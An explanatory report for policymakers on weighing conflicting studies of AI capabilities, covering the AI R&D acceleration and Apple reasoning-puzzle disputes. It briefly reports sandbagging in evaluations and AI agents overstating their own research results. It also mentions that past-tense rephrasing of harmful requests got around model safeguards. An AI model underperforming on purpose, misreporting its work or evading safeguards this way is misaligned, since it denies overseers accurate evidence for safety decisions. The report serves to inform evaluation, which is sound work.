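# How policymakers judge conflicting findings about what AI models can do

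## The evidence on AI capabilities and who has to judge it

Governments that regulate or buy artificial intelligence (AI) depend on studies of what AI models can do, and reputable studies of the same ability often reach opposite conclusions. For example, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, cites studies in which software developers with an AI assistant finished certain tasks 20–30% faster than developers without one. It also cites a trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, although they believed it had sped them up.

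Neither figure looks like a mistake. One of the studies behind the first figure, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), gave 96 Google engineers the same task and estimated a time saving of about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The second figure comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), in which 16 developers worked on software projects they already knew well. A minister who wants to know whether AI makes programmers more productive can't find out by picking one of these figures, and an average of the two would describe neither group.

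### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, usually along with code and images, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model predicts one token at a time (a token is typically a bit shorter than a word), so a page of its writing takes several hundred predictions. A second round of training, based partly on people's ratings of its answers, makes it better at following instructions. Neither round guarantees that what it writes is true. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the example of a true sentence about one person, which reads just as well with another person's name in it but may then be false.

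A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Writing these steps takes more computing power each time the model is used, and it has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a way to run programs, that let it pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Scaffolding is the software that connects the model to its tools.

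GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Two studies that name the same product may therefore have tested different things.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most headline figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone with access can run a benchmark on a new model and compare the result with earlier ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026, according to the United Nations panel. That is strong evidence of progress on such questions. The test is also nearly useless now, because a benchmark can't distinguish a very good model from a better one when every leading model scores close to the maximum.

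Another weakness of benchmarks is their choice of tasks. METR (2026), the research organisation whose staff ran the trial that found the slowdown, warns that benchmarks may cover mainly tasks that are easy to score. Real work has requirements that automatic scoring misses. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

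A controlled trial with people measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without AI, so a difference too large for chance is probably due to the AI. But the conclusion depends heavily on which outcome they measure. The United Nations panel describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems in mathematics than students without AI, but then did worse than expected in a later assessment. People can therefore cite the trial correctly for opposite conclusions, depending on which result they quote.

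Trials are also slow and expensive, and AI tools change during a trial. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its own trial with newer tools, so many developers declined to work without AI that the organisation judged its new data unreliable, though it thinks a speed-up is now likely. Surveys are cheaper, but they measure what people believe. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers early in 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had tripled the speed of their work. METR points out that developers in its earlier trial had overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

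Expert testers, or red teams, look for any input that makes a model do something harmful, or something its developer thought it could not do, rather than working through a fixed list. Finding such an input shows that the model can do it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because performance depends heavily on the prompt and another tester might have found a better one. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around a model's safeguards. In 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

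The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain databases of AI incidents, which come from ordinary use. An incident report can establish that a harm has happened outside the laboratory, but not how often, since nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many uses went well. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, its producer may not see any of that use.

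Finished work is also evidence of what a model can do. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, because a proof checker (a program that verifies each logical step) accepts or rejects the argument regardless of who or what wrote it. If the problem was previously unsolved, the model cannot have memorised a published solution. Other fields have their own checks. Bengio and colleagues mention proteins for medical use that AI systems designed and a physical laboratory then validated. It is hard to imagine better evidence that a model can do something at least once. But a finished result does not show how many attempts failed, what the work cost, or how much of it people did. The AI systems designed the proteins, for instance, under high-level human guidance.

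### Capability and performance in a test

All of this evidence is about performance, which is what a model did on one occasion under one set of conditions. Officials usually want to know about capability, which is what a model can do when used in some realistic way. A performance can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

A score may be too low because of poor elicitation. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. For example, language models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, so a tester who tried only the plain prompt would have underrated them. Becker and colleagues write that better prompts or scaffolding might have produced a speed-up in the setting they studied. A score may also be too low because of sandbagging, the term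 researchers use when a model performs worse in evaluations than in other contexts. Models have done this in experiments, and they increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Data contamination, by contrast, inflates scores. If a model's training data included a test's questions or answers, the model may reproduce what it has memorised, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would handle new questions. Most developers do not track or disclose such overlap. Partly for this reason, test makers increasingly keep their questions private.

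A score can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A multiple-choice format, for example, reduces construct validity when it lets a model reach the right option by a shortcut. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the study. Paradis and colleagues warn that their estimate may not apply to other tools or later years.

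An evaluation gap is a difference between how a model performs in tests and how it performs in real use. In one of the clearer examples in the review by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained language models further to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a buyer who compared only the scores would have missed the increase in errors.

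Even with a sound test, somebody has to choose how often a model must succeed before it counts as able to do a task. In late 2025, the best systems succeeded on half of the software tasks that take a person a little over two hours, but they reached 80% success only on tasks that take about 25 minutes. "AI can do two hours of programming" and "AI can do 25 minutes of programming" were both fair summaries of the same data. Agents have improved since, but any such summary still depends on the success rate chosen.

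### Who produces, judges and uses the evidence

Researchers at universities and independent organisations produce part of the evidence, and the companies that build the models produce much of the rest. The companies have a large advantage because they know what data they trained on and often have more capable models in house than the public can use. They also largely design the safety evaluations of their own products. The United Nations panel says that without independent assessment, assurance of safety depends mostly on the developers' goodwill. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot realistically repeat its training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

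Two jobs come between producing evidence and acting on it, and they are easy to confuse. Evidence certification means deciding whether a single piece of evidence is credible, while evidence synthesis means reviewing several pieces together, including those that conflict. In the case of the developers, certification would involve checking whether Becker and colleagues assigned the tasks properly at random and whether the developers recorded their hours accurately, with similar checks for the Google trial. Both trials might well pass. Synthesis would still be needed to work out what follows from a speed-up on one set task and a slowdown on familiar projects, because further checks on either trial alone would not resolve that question.

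Medicine has a formal system, GRADE, for rating how far to trust evidence, and long experience of reviewing conflicting trials. For AI, both certification and synthesis are at an early stage. The United Nations panel describes the institutions that independently assess AI capabilities and risks as embryonic. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody maintains a single, comprehensive and continuously updated synthesis of what AI can do, and they describe their own report as a static snapshot.

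Expert panels do most of the synthesis of evidence. Two of them write for governments around the world. One is a group of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the other is a panel that the United Nations General Assembly established in August 2025. Both assess evidence and leave policy choices to others. Safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test advanced models themselves. They produce new evidence and can check companies' claims. Forecasters estimate how likely a given capability or effect is to appear by a given date.

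Ministers, legislators and regulators then decide, mostly without being able to check the evidence they receive. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. An early mistake can therefore spread uncorrected. If a panel accepts a contaminated benchmark score, a forecaster may extrapolate from it and a regulator may base a threshold on it, and neither is likely to check the training data.

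### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers sometimes have to decide before certification and synthesis have matured. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Acting early risks creating ineffective or harmful rules, which can become entrenched. Waiting leaves people exposed to any risks the missing evidence would have revealed.

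The speed of AI development makes both risks worse than in most fields. Leading models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Some existing rules, for example, impose duties based on how much computing power was used to train a model. Training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when larger training runs were the main source of progress, but reasoning models gain much of their strength from computing power at the time of use, which these thresholds do not count. Yet a legislature that had waited for a better measure would have had no rule in the meantime. The United Nations panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and officials can soften it in several ways, including by making decisions they can revise as evidence arrives.

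Conflicting studies create a difficulty that a lack of evidence does not, because those who want to act and those who want to wait can each cite credible research. It makes sense to check first whether the findings actually contradict each other, since AI may speed up one task and slow down another. If they do conflict, policymakers need to find out why. A test may be faulty, newer models may have overtaken a result, or two research groups may mean different things by the same word. The disputes over whether models can reason, plan and report on themselves illustrate these causes in turn. Policymakers also need to allow for selective citation, because the studies that reach them may not be a fair sample of those that exist. Safety institutes can then run new tests, and statisticians can pool the results of studies that are similar enough. Some disagreement will usually remain. Panels have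 to report it accurately and forecasters can try to put probabilities on it, but officials still have to make the decision.

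## Checking that two findings contradict each other

Two findings contradict each other only if they can't both be true. Headlines rarely give enough detail to tell, so the first step is to restate each finding as a full claim that includes the model and date, the task, the elicitation, the measure of success, the people or systems the researchers compared the model with, and the uncertainty of the result.

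Restated this way, the results of the Google trial and METR's trial of experienced developers do not contradict each other, because the trials differed in date, tools, task and people.

It is easy to describe a capability without mentioning elicitation, which is how the model was set up to perform the task. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) recommends that any description of a capability specify the software around the model, its tools and the settings that control how it picks each word. "The model can't do long multiplication" may be true of a model on its own but false of the same model when it can run a program.

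Once both claims are written out, a reader can list the differences between them and ask whether any explains the gap in results. Any two studies differ in some way, so an advocate who can pick any difference can explain away every inconvenient result. A difference should count only when there is evidence that it changes results, ideally from an experiment that varied it and held everything else fixed. If such a difference explains the gap, both findings hold as narrower claims, and otherwise they contradict each other.

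### Stanford HAI's three questions

A claim can be complete and still go beyond its evidence. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests asking what exactly someone claims about the model, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

A finding may be about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. A construct, such as intelligence or reasoning, is abstract, and a test can provide only indirect evidence of it. A high score in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but it is weak evidence that the model is intelligent.

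For the third question, Salaudeen and colleagues check five kinds of validity: construct validity, external validity, content validity (whether the test covers all the relevant cases), criterion validity (whether its results agree with an established standard) and consequential validity (whether it takes account of what happens when people interpret and use the scores).

Salaudeen and colleagues apply these checks to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer only about 65% of them correctly. The narrowest claim that a high score might support is that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The researchers judge that GPQA mostly supports this claim, because experts curated the questions and good performance carries over to other graduate-level assessments.

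A broader claim is that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences. Stronger evidence for this would include questions from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and questions without answer options, since a multiple-choice format may miss deeper analysis. The broadest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason, and GPQA provides little support for it. Supporting that claim would require tests of many kinds of reasoning, including some from outside science, such as logic puzzles and philosophy, and evidence that GPQA scores agree with scores on established reasoning tests.

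The score is the same in all three cases, so a company that says its model reasons at graduate level and a critic who says nobody has shown this may agree about every number.

Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings subjective and concentrate on companies that claim too much, but the same questions apply to people who claim too little. A researcher who concludes that language models cannot reason because a model fails one kind of puzzle is also judging a broad ability by a narrow test. That is a problem even when the puzzles are sound, and some have been flawed. The questions also help identify mismatched comparisons. For example, the 95% that leading models now score on GPQA Diamond cannot be compared directly with the experts' 65%, because Diamond is a selected part of GPQA and the experts' figure is for the whole set.

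### Why a success tells more than a failure

A model has a capability if it can do the task in at least one realistic set-up, so one clean success is enough to show it. Showing that a model lacks the capability would mean ruling out every prompt, tool and budget that people might realistically try, and a failed test rules out only one combination. If one study reports a clean success and another reports a failure with a different set-up, the findings therefore don't contradict each other, and the success usually settles whether the model can do the task at all.

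*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a model's success on a test sets a lower bound on what it can do, but failure sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out the model's best performance. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of security flaws called buffer overflows. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The original measurement was presumably correct, but it would have been badly wrong to read 5% as the model's limit.

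The lower bound also may not hold for tasks unlike the test questions. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a test correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same source. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that real tasks do not come from a standardised set, so the model's performance on them could differ a good deal.

The asymmetry has exceptions on both sides. The most obvious is contamination, since a memorised answer does not show that the model could have worked it out.

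A model can also succeed by luck. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63%. Whether that counts as a capability depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked and may not mind 99 failures. A doctor who receives 100 diagnoses, one of them correct, is no better off unless another test can identify the correct one.

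A model can succeed repeatedly and still be too unreliable to use, so a full claim should state the required success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. But the newest models are hard to place on this scale because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise warn that the abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

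Some failures are informative. If a model fails all of 300 independent attempts, its true success rate in that set-up is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail every attempt only about 5% of the time. This result applies only to the set-up tested, but strong elicitation can extend the conclusion to some others. Testers may be able to do things ordinary users cannot, such as training the model further for the task or using a version without safety training. If they still fail, people with less skill and access will probably fail too.

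Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this for deliberate misuse, where testers need to find only what an attacker could find. They doubt that testers can match a hostile state, and note that the testers' advantage disappears if someone steals the model. They also warn that a model might underperform on purpose, and that further training may not bring out skills that humans can't demonstrate to it. These are good reasons for caution about the most capable models, but a thousand failures by expert teams are still stronger evidence than one failure by a beginner. A failed test should lower the probability that a model has the capability, and should lower it more if a capable model would probably have passed. When thorough testing doesn't find a capability, officials can reasonably conclude something like "people with fewer resources than these testers probably can't get the model to do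 this", which is often what they need to know.

### Whether AI can do AI research

Companies' safety policies call for monitoring whether AI can automate AI research. In the second half of 2026, five groups published evidence on this question that seems to conflict.

The clearest success is in experimental design. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight research problems, such as selecting training data. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the programs for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100, an AI chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked with the same coding agent and limits. The best human attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model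 counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a harder test of whether AI agents can invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' own write-ups overstated these results, so a study that relied on them would have reported that the agents came much closer to matching the human technique.

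In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimates that in October the agents used in its own daily work completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

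METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a whole company. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

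| Source | Models and date | Task | Elicitation | Measure and comparison | Result and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | Designing experiments for set problems | Fixed coding agent, 40 chip-hours, little tuning | Computing time to reach a score, against the best expert attempt per problem | 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) |
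| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, October 2026 | Inventing a training technique | Agents with thousands of dollars of computing time | Share of the gain from a published human technique | 15% and 2%, for one technique |
| Kirgis and colleagues | AI agents, July 2026 | Two unpublished research questions | Agents did all the engineering | Verdict of the original researchers | Both results rejected |
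| OpenAI | OpenAI's own agents, October 2026 | Research tasks of two to four hours | Working unaided inside the company | Share of tasks completed | About 46%, from 25% to 79% by type of task |
| METR | Anthropic's released and internal models, October 2026 | Improving models on well-defined tasks | Staff and AI working together | Pace of progress, against Anthropic's earlier pace | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

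This check resolves much of the apparent disagreement. Owen and Bye ask whether AI can automate AI research and answer "not yet". METR's estimate does not contradict them, because Anthropic's researchers work with AI and can correct it, and a tool can double a team's pace without being able to replace any of its members.

OpenAI's figures and the two rejected projects are also compatible, because a project consists of many tasks. OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time. If a project took ten steps, each with a 79% chance of success, and nobody corrected any mistakes, it would succeed about 9% of the time. At 46% per step, it would succeed far less than 1% of the time. Real agents can notice and fix some of their errors, so this calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast, but it shows how agents can do fairly well on short tasks and still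 fail at long ones. The 46% also depends on which tasks the staff chose to hand over.

The results from *TasteVal* and Epoch AI come from different tasks and different models. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most either followed a known recipe or combined known parts. The human experts submitted no inventions either, so this result does not show that humans invent while models only optimise. These experts had a fixed budget, whereas Epoch AI's standard was a technique that researchers had published after it worked. Most human teams given the same problem and budget might also have fallen short of that standard. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's problem but still did not match the human result. They already knew of the technique, so their scores are poor evidence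 of invention.

Dividing the work between agents does not explain the gap. In *TasteVal*, a separate agent wrote the models' programs, while Epoch AI tested agents on research from start to finish. Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether this mattered by having Claude Opus 4.8 also write its own programs. It was 0.80 times as efficient as the experts when it did so and 0.84 times as efficient with a separate agent, a difference well within chance.

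Even figures as far apart as 2 and 12 can be compatible. Anthropic staff informally report that AI speeds up their work about 12 times, which seems to clash with METR's estimate of a twofold speedup in overall progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how both could be right. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through more computing power for training and through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that with computing power fixed, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. To make discovery two to three times as fast, labour would have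 to become four to nine times as productive, and more than that as the easy improvements run out. Her estimate is roughly 10 times, with wide uncertainty. The result depends heavily on the square-root assumption, so it shows only that the two figures can be compatible.

The same experiments can also support different conclusions depending on the measure used. In *TasteVal*, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing time used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. It is accurate to say either that progress has sped up sharply or that it is steady, so a reader has to decide whether efficiency or final quality matters for the question at hand.

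Two disagreements remain. The first is whether skill on well-defined problems carries over to open-ended research. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems came with quick, accurate scoring. When they withheld the scoring on four of them, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to use the scoring. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies on the company's own version of that index, so a doubling measured that way might correspond to less than a doubling in messier work.

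The tests also do not cover every part of research. *TasteVal* leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This is evidence of a present weakness, but it does not show how fast the models are improving. When Jaffe and Sherburn work out what their trend would imply for forecasts, they assume that the skills they did not measure improve at the same rate as those they did. Nobody has yet tested that assumption. It would help to test the same models and experts on both kinds of skill, with equal budgets.

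The other surviving disagreement is about Anthropic, and the two sides had largely the same data. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of a report, Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of the time was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

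The two statements agree if taken literally, because 1.97 is less than 2. But METR's later estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, which is far too wide to show whether Anthropic is above or below 2. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. METR also measures recent progress against the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be the pace that Anthropic's policy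 refers to.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute in the usual way, by repeating the analysis with different choices, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's remain uncertain about what it shows.

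## Reasoning and the problem of faulty tests

Outsiders can examine a disputed result far more closely when the test is public. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. They published their prompts and the rules of every puzzle, and within the month a critic pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. It took several more experiments to separate the failures caused by the faulty test from the real ones.

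### The puzzles and the collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles because they distrusted mathematics benchmarks. Human contestants had scored higher on the 2025 edition of an American school competition than on the 2024 edition, but models had scored lower. One explanation is that the training data included the 2024 questions. With a puzzle, researchers can raise the difficulty without changing the rules.

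The researchers used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disk may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps the positions of red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, a puzzle long used in planning research, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

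The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks.

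Two further results suggested that the collapse reflected more than ordinary difficulty. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but shorter reasoning near the point of collapse, even though most attempts were well below the token limit. When the researchers put a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

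### Lawsen's reply

Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. Its most damaging point was that Apple used a three-person boat for larger groups, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. The scoring program still marked every attempt as a failure, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero.

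Lawsen also objected that some of the puzzles required answers longer than the models' output limit. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks about 82,000, which is over the limit. Apple's original tests went up to 20 disks, so no model could have passed the largest of them, however well it reasoned. Lawsen cited a transcript in which a model stopped listing moves and wrote that this was to avoid making the answer too long.

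Finally, Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. They mostly succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. One of them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose accuracy had collapsed in Apple's test. Lawsen admits to running too few trials for reliable statistics.

An earlier version of the reply was also flawed, because it wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. That assumption put the token limit at about seven disks, almost exactly where accuracy had collapsed, and made the explanation look much better than it was. The corrected version acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit.

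### Which criticisms survived

Apple's researchers revised their paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and defended the rest.

The evidence on output length mostly supports them. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. With ten disks, which need 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100. A model that stopped to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list, not an illegal move. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution.

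The river-crossing results were quite different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 trips without ever separating an actor from their agent. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. Neither Apple's zero scores on the impossible crossings nor this success with 100 pairs is much evidence about models' ability to plan.

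The models Apple tested also mostly failed with three pairs, a puzzle that has an 11-move solution, so the criticism of the boat doesn't apply to this result. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable crossings in a two-person boat, the size Apple used for three pairs, so the failure is probably specific to certain models rather than general to reasoning models.

Other critics gave the models tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini, working in text alone, could not get five pairs across the river and sometimes labelled solvable puzzles "logically impossible". Once it could run programs, it solved a crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first method failed in its own simulation, so it switched to another. This single example doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows a model finding and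 correcting a mistake.

In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) ran a larger comparison, with five attempts per puzzle size. Without tools, DeepSeek-R1 solved the seven-disk puzzle every time but never solved the nine-disk one. When it wrote code for a computer to run, it succeeded every time at every size tested, up to 13 disks. The four models failed all 480 attempts at Checker Jumping, with or without tools.

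They write that they kept Apple's boat sizes in the river-crossing puzzles, yet they report that DeepSeek-R1 with code solved four out of five crossings with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. Those puzzles have no solution if the boat holds three. Either the boat was bigger than they state or their checker accepted wrong answers. In both cases, a study meant to correct Apple's test has a problem with the same puzzle.

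Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing tools defeats the purpose of the test. They argue that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who sets integration by hand doesn't learn whether a student can do it if the student uses software. This is a fair point about the Tower of Hanoi, which is a common beginner's programming exercise. *From Proof to Program* (2025) lends it some support. It found that access to code raised models' final accuracy in mathematics by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the reasoning they showed became shallower. Officials who want to know what people can do with a model should allow the tools that people have, while researchers studying what the model can work out unaided should remove them.

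### Missing reasoning or accumulated slips

A model can have the right method for solving a puzzle and still fail, because one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. If errors are independent, the chances of getting each move right multiply, as they did for the steps in the ten-step research project. Ten disks require 1,023 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move has a 0.999^1,023, or about 36%, chance of a faultless run.

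| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

Khan and colleagues reasonably object that Apple never compared its results with a baseline of this kind. But the simplest version of the explanation, a constant error rate per move, does not match the results. First errors at around move 100 suggest an accuracy of about 99% per move. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have failed a quarter of the five-disk puzzles, but its score on them was nearly perfect. With 12 disks, it made its first error before move 50. The model was therefore less accurate per move in larger puzzles.

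Slips may become more common as a task gets longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a faultless run fell below 50% within 15 steps. Accuracy per step declined as the run went on, and declined further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of the model's earlier answers. Reasoning removed the effect of planted mistakes in the Qwen models, so that effect probably doesn't explain why the reasoning models Apple tested failed. Reasoning also allowed much longer runs. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps in one answer with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude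 Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that also covers reasoning models. At each step of a repetitive task, a model must pick out the few relevant tokens from a long text, and it does so slightly inaccurately. They propose that these inaccuracies add up over the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length *c* is 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)), where *r* is a small noise rate.

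If errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, a model that is 99% accurate on a 31-move puzzle would solve 92% of 255-move puzzles and 72% of 1,023-move puzzles. If errors accumulate as in this formula, it would solve about 7% and 0.4%. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the model never stops reasoning, although these figures are illustrative and not fitted to Apple's data. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, but there were systematic deviations in some cases and it failed completely in one. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models they tested.

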